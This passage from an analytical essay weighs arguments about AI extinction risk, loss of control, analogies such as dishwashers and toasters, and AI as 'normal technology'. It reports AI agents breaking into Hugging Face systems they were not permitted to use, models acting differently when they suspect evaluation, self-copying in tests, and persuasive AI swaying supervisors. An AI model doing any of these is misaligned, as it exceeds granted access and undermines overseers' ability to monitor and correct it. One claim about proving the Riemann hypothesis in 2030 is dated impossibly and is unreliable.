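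The researchers judged nuclear weapons the least likely to cause human extinction, since the existing arsenals would probably leave survivors even if someone used all of them. They found disease harder to rule out, though something would have to reach the isolated communities that escaped the first wave. Making the planet uninhabitable would take powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale. In every case, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control physical systems, get people to help it or at least not notice, and keep itself running after there was nobody left to maintain it.

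Hiltzik reports the RAND team's conclusion that extinction "cannot be ruled out" and adds that they thought it probably should be. The study itself makes the weaker claim that the team did not find a certain route to extinction. Hiltzik also quotes Vermeer's recent remark that extinction forecasts are better understood as "prophecies", because each relies on assumptions nobody can test. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* similarly complains that most of the insiders who give probabilities know very little about the fields through which extinction would have to come. The RAND team at least looked at those fields, and its work is good evidence against treating extinction as the obvious result of losing control. It also makes Alexander's estimate of one in three look high, unless he has reason to think a superintelligence would get round these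 obstacles.

The study considers dangers that people already understand, and a machine far better than us at science might find others. This is a fair point in principle, but it is impossible to test, which brings it close to Russell's teapot.

The requirement that an AI want human extinction is more doubtful. Bostrom's gorillas are in danger because people want their forests, not because anyone decided to exterminate them. A machine economy that kept expanding could ruin the climate or the food supply as a side effect. That would probably take a long time, and people could see it coming, but the warning would help only if they still had the power to stop it.

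Hiltzik takes comfort from the fact that all three routes require human action, but his own column gives an example of human action failing to prevent harm. He says that in the Iran war the American military relied on AI to identify a target, which turned out to be a primary school. People still made the decision and dropped the bombs, which he says killed as many as 180 people.

The study's standard is also very strict, because only the death of everyone would meet it. A pandemic that killed one person in ten, or about 800 million people, would fall far short.

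## Dishwashers, toasters and calculators as models of AI

Sceptics often answer the fear of losing control by comparing AI with something harmless and familiar. Floridi uses dishwashers and toasters, others use calculators, and Yann LeCun has used jet aircraft. People who fear losing control also make comparisons, such as with gorillas at the mercy of humans. Any two things are alike in some way, so each comparison should be judged by whether the likeness supports the conclusion drawn from it.

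### When a resemblance is evidence

To argue from analogy is to conclude that, because two things are alike in some ways, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785, Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them. The planets do share these features with the Earth, but these features are not what makes a planet habitable.

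Counting resemblances is therefore not much use. The philosopher Paul Bartha instead proposes two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the feature being inferred in the familiar case, and the new case must not differ in any important way that would break that connection.

An extra resemblance can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold hinders life, so the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars then than now.

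People can sometimes draw a useful analogy without knowing the cause of the similarity. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He couldn't explain the connection, but the two agreed wherever he could compare them, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made." Gentner (2025) makes the general point in *Analogy* that an analogy suggests inferences, which people then have to evaluate.

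The comparison with household machines depends on why those machines are harmless. If a dishwasher is harmless because it has no mind, a mindless AI should be harmless too. If it is harmless for some other reason, the comparison works only if that reason also applies to the AI.

### The dishwasher and its box

Floridi says that AlphaZero differs from a human player in the way a dishwasher differs from a person washing up. He had explained the idea three years earlier in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019). The founders of AI research defined their problem in 1955 as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Floridi argues that such behavior is no evidence that the machine itself is intelligent, any more than clean plates are evidence that a dishwasher is.

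The dishwasher succeeds because engineers gave it an easier job. They built a waterproof box that the owner loads, and spraying hot water inside it for long enough cleans the dishes. A humanoid robot standing at the sink would have to pick up each greasy glass and judge when it was clean. Floridi calls the engineers' approach "enveloping", after the robotics term "envelope", which means the space within which a robot can work successfully.

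Floridi distinguishes a task's difficulty, the skill it requires, from its complexity, the computing steps and memory it requires. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, while chess is easy to learn but very complex. Machines handle complexity much better than difficulty, so engineers redesign tasks to require less skill. A Spanish team built TEO, a robot 1.8 metres tall that can iron a shirt if somebody lays it on the board. Floridi doubts that such robots are the future, and expects boxes that take in wrinkled clothes and return ironed ones.

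In an earlier paper, *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), Floridi claimed that people had been enveloping the whole world for decades without quite noticing. He argued that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings suited them better, not because anyone had built real intelligence.

The dishwasher example shows that a completely different, mindless process can produce the same result, so it is a mistake to conclude from AlphaZero's victories that it thinks like a grandmaster. But the difference in process does not limit the results. Floridi himself reports that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, about seven times as many as a large encyclopedia selected from the whole history of the game, and it then played better than anyone.

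He does suggest one limit, which depends on the kind of rules a task has. The rules of chess determine every possible move, so a machine can generate any number of games from the rules alone. The rules of football only regulate something people already did, kicking a ball, and no machine could work out from them how a match will go. Where people can turn a task into something like chess, Floridi expects AI to become the best player on the planet. Elsewhere it needs data from the world. For instance, nobody knows the "rules" by which brain tumours grow, so a machine can't train on invented tumours.

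But Floridi thinks AI can outperform experts even with tumours, by learning from scans. The limit he describes is more on how machines learn than on how well they perform. Hacking is rather like chess, because a machine can practise it on copies of a program.

Enveloping confines machines less firmly than it seems to. Floridi grants that more capable machines need less of it. In 2019 he found a driverless shuttle plausible at an airport, but not a driverless school bus in his village, where it would have to cope with snow and missing signals. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. The company maps the streets in detail beforehand but doesn't rebuild them.

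Enveloping the world also extends what software can reach. A dishwasher is confined to its box, but programs can get into online banking and networked power stations. Floridi recognised this in the same 2011 paper that describes machines with "the intelligence of a toaster". He warned that cyberattacks would become more lethal as people came to rely on digital systems, and that crippling an enemy's infrastructure would soon be like "zapping its pacemaker rather than hacking its mobile".

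A dishwasher is harmless because it can do so little, with or without a mind. Even one with the mind of a murderer could do no worse than scald somebody or flood the kitchen. The comparison is fair reassurance about AlphaZero, which can only choose moves in board games. But Floridi's conclusion covers "any apocalyptic vision of AI", including visions of machines that can do far more.

Floridi's later work also makes the dishwasher comparison look odd. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) calls language models a form of agency never seen before. He contrasts them with a sea wave, which affects its surroundings but cannot learn to do so better. A dishwasher is like the wave in this respect, because it does not learn to wash better. He also says that comparing language models to parrots helps "only partially", because the models combine what they have learned in new ways. The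 same objection seems to apply to comparing them to dishwashers.

### Andreessen's toaster

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published a widely read defence of AI in June 2023. In its central passage, quoted in Fortune (2023), he argues that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill you, because it isn't alive and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". Andreessen uses the toaster as an example of something without life or desires, whereas Floridi uses it as an example of something without intelligence.

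We can reasonably infer that something lifeless has no wish to kill anyone, but we need to know how it works to conclude that it won't do serious harm. A toaster heats bread until a timer runs out, without comparing possible actions by their likely results. A chess program isn't alive either, but it makes thousands of such comparisons before each move, and an AI agent can choose which programs to run and which messages to send in a similar way. Andreessen is probably right that AI doesn't want things as animals do, but unlike a toaster, it can pursue a goal without desires.

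Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, also describes AI as an ordinary program that people own and control "like any other technology". But people can own a technology without controlling it. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to Fortune, Andreessen also says that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but only responds to prompts. Agents do usually start from a prompt, but one prompt can now start hours of work that nobody watches.

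### Calculators and horses

Another objection is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell lists this among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". He still answers it in *Human Compatible*, where he says that arithmetic is not the same as intelligence and that being good at it doesn't equip a calculator to take over the world.

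The objection still refutes the claim that a machine becomes dangerous as soon as it beats people at something, since calculators and chess programs have beaten people for decades without trouble. It doesn't apply to I. J. Good's argument, which concerns a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. A calculator, however fast, only answers the question somebody types in and then stops.

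The Physics Today review of Russell's book mentions a similar objection, that horses have superhuman strength but haven't taken over the world. Horses are a more interesting example than calculators because they are alive and have desires, sometimes strong enough to make them throw a rider. People control horses anyway because people are better at planning. If danger came mainly from life and desire, as Andreessen suggests, we should worry more about horses than about any computer.

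### Jet engines

In a post on X in May 2024, LeCun compared urgent calls to control superhuman AI to a demand in 1925 for ways to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. The turbojet did not exist in 1925. He added that long-haul jets became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering, without any magic recipe.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) survey such objections and reject them. Several resemble this argument, including the claims that nobody made rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly and that nobody could have designed airbags before thinking of cars. They reply that AI already acts in the world, so work on safety can go on alongside work on the systems. They also discuss the remark that fearing superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and quote the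 answer that it is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

LeCun uses the comparison to argue both that it is too early to work on safety and that ordinary engineering will be enough. The first claim is less convincing now than when he made it. In the same post, he said that we first needed a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He still doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and he may be right. But since the break-ins of 2026, safety engineers have had plenty of real failures to study.

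His point about engineering is stronger than the toaster comparison because it explains what made a technology safe. Jets became safe because people learned from crashes. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months. The authorities grounded the fleet, and investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal tore. Later aircraft were much safer as a result. OpenAI's pauses and tighter controls in 2026 were an attempt at something similar.

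This method works for aircraft because people outside the crash survive to investigate it, and because a fuselage in a tank fails in much the same way as one in the air. AI models are harder to test because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated. Learning from failure should still work for most faults in AI systems, but it would not work for a failure that people noticed too late to correct, which is the kind that Bostrom and Russell fear.

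### Six features

People who worry about AI point to features that household machines mostly lack. In the table, the chess program is AlphaZero, and the agent is a language model from late 2026 that can use software tools on its own.

| Feature | Dishwasher | Calculator | Chess program | Agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does many kinds of task | No: it washes dishes | No: it does arithmetic | No: it plays a few board games | Yes, unevenly: it writes programs and proves theorems but slips on spreadsheets |
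| Chooses intermediate steps | No: the cycle is fixed | No: the user chooses each operation | Yes, but only moves in a game | Yes: it decides which files to open and which programs to run |
| Learned its behaviour | No: engineers set the cycle | No: engineers wrote the procedure | Yes: it learned by playing itself | Yes: it learned from text and from trial and error |
| Acts in surroundings nobody prepared for it | No: it works in a sealed box | No: it receives only key presses | No: the rules fix every possible position | Partly: it can use systems built for people, but does little in the physical world |
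| Copies itself, or is easy to copy | No: a factory has to build each one | Partly: people can copy a calculator app | Yes: people can copy the file | Yes: people run thousands of copies, and some models have copied themselves in tests |
| Helps to design its successor | Hardly: it has no part in design work | Hardly: it does sums for engineers | Partly: its games train its next version | Partly: it does much of the research work under supervision |

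Some of these marks are debatable. In one test of self-copying, for example, which researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024, two open models copied themselves to run as separate programs. The researchers had supplied the tools and told the models to do it, so this is evidence that the models can copy themselves, but not that they tend to. The mark for unprepared surroundings depends on what counts as preparation. People built the internet for software, but Hugging Face hadn't prepared its computers for an attack by OpenAI's agents.

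The worry is about these features occurring together, because none of them is alarming alone. AlphaZero learned its behaviour and chooses its own steps, and it has never hurt anyone. People can safely copy a calculator app onto a billion phones. But a system that can choose its own steps across many kinds of task can reach a result by routes its developers never considered. If it also learned its behaviour, nobody can predict those routes by checking a list of instructions. And if people run a thousand copies, the same fault can appear in all of them.

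The dishwasher has none of the six features, and the calculator has hardly any. Like AI, they lack a mind, which is the feature Floridi and Andreessen care about, but they differ from AI in nearly everything that might make it dangerous. By Bartha's second condition, these differences are important, and they break the connection on which the argument depends. The chess program is a much fairer comparison, but sceptics who want to reassure people seldom choose it, because it beats everyone even though nobody taught it to win.

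### Dangerous things without minds

Something can lack intelligence and still be dangerous. The smallpox virus had no brain and no desires, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, yet it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Andreessen's sentence about the toaster would be just as true of smallpox, which didn't want to kill anyone.

Software is a closer case. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that was supposed to spread quietly from computer to computer. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected some administrators to fake a positive answer, so he made the program install itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else. By a common estimate, the worm hit about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the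 time. Morris couldn't stop it, even though it was far less intelligent than any chatbot.

These examples refute the general principle that something without intelligence can't do great harm, but they don't show that AI is like a virus. Floridi could also reply that his subject is domination, and that smallpox never dominated anybody. People eradicated smallpox by 1980, partly because the virus couldn't deliberately resist the vaccination campaign. This suggests that competence matters, because a threat that can plan is harder to defeat. Floridi's theory allows for agents that plan well without understanding anything, and such an agent would be more dangerous than smallpox in that respect.

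### Gorillas, new species and the broom

The same test should apply to the comparisons made by people who fear superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas partly passes it. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on human decisions because people are better at planning and cooperating. That is good evidence that strength does not protect a species from a cleverer one.

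Developers design AI systems, influence their goals and test them before release, though they often do these things badly. Gorillas did none of this to people, so Bostrom's comparison supports his conclusion only if developers' efforts fail. He and his critics disagree about whether they will.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested in 2024 that people think of AI as a new digital species. The phrase brings to mind competition for food and territory. Species compete because they reproduce with small variations, and the variants that leave more offspring become common. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that something like this could happen to AI, as companies keep the systems that beat their rivals' and drop the rest. That would be a real mechanism, but at present developers and customers decide which models survive. This looks more like dog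 breeding, which made dogs friendly, than like the evolution of wolves. The species analogy fits either outcome, depending on who does the selecting, so it can't be used to predict which one to expect.

The sorcerer's apprentice comes from a poem by Goethe. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, can't remember the word that stops it, and splits it with an axe, but then both halves fetch water. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used the story in the 1960s to warn about machines that do what people ask instead of what they want. It is an excellent illustration because the broom has no malice and the attempt to stop it makes things worse.

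Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice is very weak evidence about AI. The broom floods the house because Goethe wrote it that way, so the story shows no real connection between the command and the flood that could carry over to AI. The story also fits today's language models badly, since they would usually infer that the apprentice only wanted enough water for a bath.

### Dennett's autopilot

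In *The Singularity*, a short 2015 essay, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett took nearly the same view of the machines as Floridi but reached a more worrying conclusion. He thought the singularity had the marks of an urban legend, with a little scientific plausibility and a thrilling punchline. He saw AI as the latest advance in autopilots, a tool that gets its power by leaving out the worries, memories and distractions of a human mind.

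But he also used the calculator to show how people lose control. It is foolish to do long sums on paper when you have a calculator, or to navigate by memory when GPS does it better. If a machine diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Each of these decisions makes sense, but he argued that together they hand over civilisation to machines that can't think.

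Dennett had no objection to this as long as people avoided overestimating the machines' understanding and letting their own skills decay. He doubted that they would avoid either. He gave the internet as an example of dependence. If it crashed, he wrote, panic would set in and "we could destroy society in a few days". He thought the real danger was giving "basically clueless machines" authority far beyond their competence.

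The calculator is a good model for how relying on AI could erode skills. People who rely on calculators do get worse at mental arithmetic, and there is no obvious reason why diagnosis or programming should be different. Floridi's warning about misplaced trust was also timely. He himself expected a great deal from medical uses of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, but doctors later found some of its advice on cancer treatment unsafe, and IBM sold most of its health business in 2022.

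Dennett left out the possibility that a machine could be competent and still do the wrong thing. His remedy is to give a machine no more authority than its abilities justify, which helps less as those abilities grow. He also assumed that machines have only the authority people give them, but the agents in July 2026 got into systems that nobody had permitted them to use. Still, Dennett's argument is a problem for Floridi. Both men believed that the machines understand nothing, but Dennett thought this lack of understanding was a large part of the danger.

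### Pulling the plug

Defenders of the dishwasher comparison can argue, more convincingly than in the replies considered so far, that breadth is a matter of degree. A phone does more than a calculator, an agent does more than a phone, and nobody can point to the place on this scale where a tool becomes a threat. They can add that an agent also has an envelope, although a much bigger one, made up of data centres, electricity, network connections and passwords that people provide and can take away. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "AI can be just a tool" and "we can always just turn it off" as separate objections, but they are strongest together, because people can stop using a tool.

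The first half of this reply is true but not very comforting, since small differences of degree can have large effects when a process repeats. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease. If each case leads to 0.9 new ones, about 5 people will catch it in the fiftieth round of infection, compared with about 117,000 if each case leads to 1.1. Nobody would notice much difference in the first week. It is uncertain whether more capable agents will set off such a process, but the fact that they differ from calculators only in degree doesn't rule it out.

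The claim that people can withdraw the environment AI systems depend on is a much better reason for calm than any argument about minds or toasters. For now it is mostly correct, since no AI system runs its own power station and people did stop the agents in July. It explains why the murderous dishwasher is harmless, and it would hold even if the machines were conscious.

But this reason can stop applying. People have to notice that something is wrong before they switch a system off, and OpenAI didn't notice. They also need to control every copy. Once a company publishes a model's files, anyone with enough computers can run it, and switching it off everywhere would require all its users to agree.

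Switching the machines off also becomes more disruptive. Floridi expects people to go on adapting the world to their machines, and warned in 2011 that they may then have to adapt themselves. The owner of a broken dishwasher can wash up by hand, but a bank that has let AI agents run its payments for five years might have nobody left who knows how to run them.

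## Whether AI could transform the world as a normal technology

Machines can change a society deeply without having minds or setting off an intelligence explosion. A bank that can no longer run its payments without AI agents, for example, depends on them even if none is more intelligent than a human clerk. AI that changes society on the largest scale is usually called transformative AI.

### What "transformative" means

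The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky then ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of AI one of its main causes. Transformative AI, in his rough definition, is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI meets if at least one of these is true:

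1. It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that causes such a transition.
2. It could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the jobs that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time work or over half of its wages.
3. It is itself the main cause of the transition, for instance as a technology for surveillance or war.

Karnofsky deliberately left out consciousness and emotions, and he allowed for systems that lack many human abilities. A government whose software could read and analyze every citizen's messages might meet the third condition, even if its machines could do nothing else well. Karnofsky's concern would therefore stand even if Good's intelligence explosion were refuted and Floridi were right that machines understand nothing.

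In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He admitted that he based this largely on undocumented conversations, many of them with three friends who were fairly junior researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy later stressed the size of the change it had in mind, because people often use "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution" to mean something much smaller.

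### Methods, applications and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and think AI could matter as much. They object to treating AI as a separate species, or as a force that decides its own future. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have brought out the contrast with those views.

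Their main claim is that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from any effect on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages. A large language model, for example, is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple programs. In the last stage, society adapts, in this case to software that people can tailor to themselves.

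Each stage can move only so fast, and most benchmarks measure only the first stage. A company can release a better model overnight, but its customers then have to learn what the model is good for, reorganise their work around it and sometimes get a law changed. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the cost of the delay is well known. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O’Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people can change their behaviour, which has little to do with how quickly the technology improves.

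So Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades even if progress never slows. They were puzzled when readers adopted their view after finding GPT-5 disappointing, because the view was just as consistent with an impressive GPT-5. They also doubt that self-improvement would change much, because a better design would not remove obstacles outside the machine.

The long chain also gives people many places to intervene. To stop fraudulent emails, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on spam filters and safer browsers more than on models that refuse to write them. They recommend audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can reach, and think that controlling AI this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against that. They could fairly answer that OpenAI had neglected the kind of precautions they recommend, but their plan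 depends on companies taking them. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, points out that their case against drastic new policies doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs.

### What happened with electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial generating station in New York in 1882. Nearly 40 years later, the effect of electric dynamos still barely showed in the productivity statistics, according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*.

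In 1990 the economic historian Paul David explained why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts, and every machine had to stand close to a shaft. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor. That required new buildings and a generation of managers who knew how to use them. Around 1900 electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

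This is good evidence that adoption can be slow, but electricity still changed nearly everything about how people live and work. The Industrial Revolution, Karnofsky's own yardstick, also transformed life slowly. British income per person grew by less than 1% a year between 1760 and 1830, and few people at the time would have guessed that they were living through a revolution. But slow growth adds up, and an economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century. If AI follows the pattern of electricity or the steam engine, we should expect a great deal of gradual change.

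Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that their expectations about AI and jobs are at the more aggressive end of what economists predict. Some critics therefore think "normal" is the wrong word. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that a world in which machines do most of the mental work would be highly abnormal, however they came to do it. *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

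### Railways, cars and aircraft

In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026, Jerry Kaplan argues that AI needs rules, just as printing, railways, cars, aviation and nuclear energy did. He wants governments to set clear standards and have independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems. He opposes a ban on superintelligence because nobody could say which research it would cover.

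Kaplan's main example is the car. Road accidents kill over a million people a year and cost the United States at least $460 billion annually, yet societies accept this because driving is so useful. He expects AI drivers to cut that toll by 80% to 90%.

The car is a less comforting precedent than he suggests. New York became the first American state to make drivers wear seat belts in 1984, 76 years after Ford introduced the Model T. Such slow learning was tolerable because each crash killed only a few people. Nuclear energy, also on his list, is a better comparison for anyone who fears a single enormous accident, and governments control it with inspectors, treaties and strict limits on who may own the fuel. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) adds a different objection, that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet.

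### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim that AI is adopted slowly with about 50 programs used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most of these programs still use decades-old statistical methods. Institutions have reason to be careful, since a widely used tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

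*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious ones, such as hospitals and courts. There is still no good AI tool for sepsis, but in a study from about 2024, 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. They didn't wait for a hospital committee to buy it. The AI Futures Project considers AI companies themselves the most important adopters, followed by governments and armed forces.

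They are clearly right about AI companies, which use their newest models immediately and face few rules that slow them down. The doctors are a weaker example. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still works in a hospital with the same wards, forms and staff as before, like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one big motor.

The two sides also disagree about why driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety limited the pace, because engineers could let the cars learn on busier roads only after they had proved safe on quieter ones. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real obstacle was that machines needed far more practice than people, and this can improve. Both explanations seem partly right. But examiners pass a teenager after a short test because they already know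 what human drivers are like. They would want much more evidence about a new kind of driver, however quickly it had learned.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions already looks doubtful. They expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't obviously against your interests. But it is a problem for a plan that leaves control to human supervisors, since a persuasive AI might win them over.

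### How fast people are adopting it

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they have different ideas about how technology changes history, and less because of technical facts. Adoption is one of the few parts of the dispute that anyone can measure now, but the available figures measure quite different things.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At that rate, about six points a year, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor, though AI is still spreading faster than electric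 motors did. However, the survey counts all businesses equally, whatever their size, and a business can answer yes even if only one employee uses a chatbot.

Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their profits stayed at 37%. The first figure supports the AI Futures Project's view, and the second is what you would expect from the history of the dynamo. Both rely on managers' reports about their own companies, and managers have reasons to sound up to date.

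User numbers are the best evidence for rapid adoption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures are a poor measure of how much people use it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after the more capable "thinking" models came out, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. That changed when GPT-5 began switching users to them automatically.

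The AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It prefers to look at what customers pay. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. By August 2026 it was over $40 billion, as The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Few companies of any size have grown so fast. But revenue reflects what customers hope to get from AI as well as what they have already got.

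So far, people have adopted AI unusually quickly, while organisations have changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this, but it is little evidence about AI companies, where the AI Futures Project expects the decisive changes.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will remain a broadly normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives and spreads within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all.

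They disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress, and they expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

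The signatories expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, and none of them uses "normal" to mean harmless. They say that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control over anything critical.

All five thought that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That may have been too cautious, since Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis only a year later. But a mathematician chose the approach, so the proof may narrowly fall short of independent discovery.

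### Steady progress to the same place

Noah Smith, an American economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, thinks the argument over an intelligence explosion matters less than either side believes. He wrote in November 2026 that AI had gone in about three years from failing to add two numbers to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody counts this as an explosion. If progress continues at the same steady rate, he expects machines to be superhuman in most fields within relatively few years.

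He also thinks slowing AI down would do little about a real intelligence explosion. Halving the pace might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and he doubts that alignment research could keep up once the explosion began.

Smith is probably right that steady progress and an explosion could lead to much the same machines. But he assumes that steady progress will continue, which nobody can know from the progress so far. He also gives too little weight to time. Five years is long enough to pass laws, build a team of inspectors and learn from several serious accidents. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how people adapt, those years matter a great deal.

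Smith's point about the economy is more original. Earlier technologies had little effect on an industry until they were good enough to be worth buying, and then productivity there rose very quickly for a while and stopped rising. He cites studies that found this pattern for electrification and for computer-controlled machines, and calls the results "little local Singularities". Economists, by contrast, like to model better AI as producing a smooth rise in output.

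Suppose ten industries each need two years to switch to AI. If one industry starts every three years, the whole change takes 29 years and looks gradual in national statistics, although it is sudden for the people in each industry. If all ten start within the same three years, the whole change takes five years. Engineers had to adapt electric motors to each kind of machine, whereas a new language model tends to be better at most tasks at once. Industries could therefore start switching to AI much closer together than they did with electricity, even if every firm reorganises as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

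### Losing influence by degrees

Slow change can also do serious harm. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, trace how it could happen step by step.

They argue that laws and elections are part of why institutions serve people, but that institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When AI can do a job more cheaply, an employer has good reason to use it, and one that refuses may lose business to rivals that use it. As more employers switch to AI, wages become a smaller part of the economy. Companies focus more on whoever still has money to spend, and governments get more of their revenue from the owners of machines. Strikes then disrupt very little, and a government that can police the streets with machines has less to fear from protests.

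The effects in each area worsen those in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, while AI systems write more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. By the time most people want to change course, they may no longer be able to.

The process is hard to notice because nobody has to become poorer at first. The figures below are invented, with today's economy set at 100.

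| Size of the economy | Share paid as wages | Wages | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 250 | 40% | 100 | 150 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |

Wages rise by two-thirds in the first step and stay the same in the second, so workers have little reason to object. Wages fall below their starting level only in the last row, when a general strike would affect 5% of the economy.

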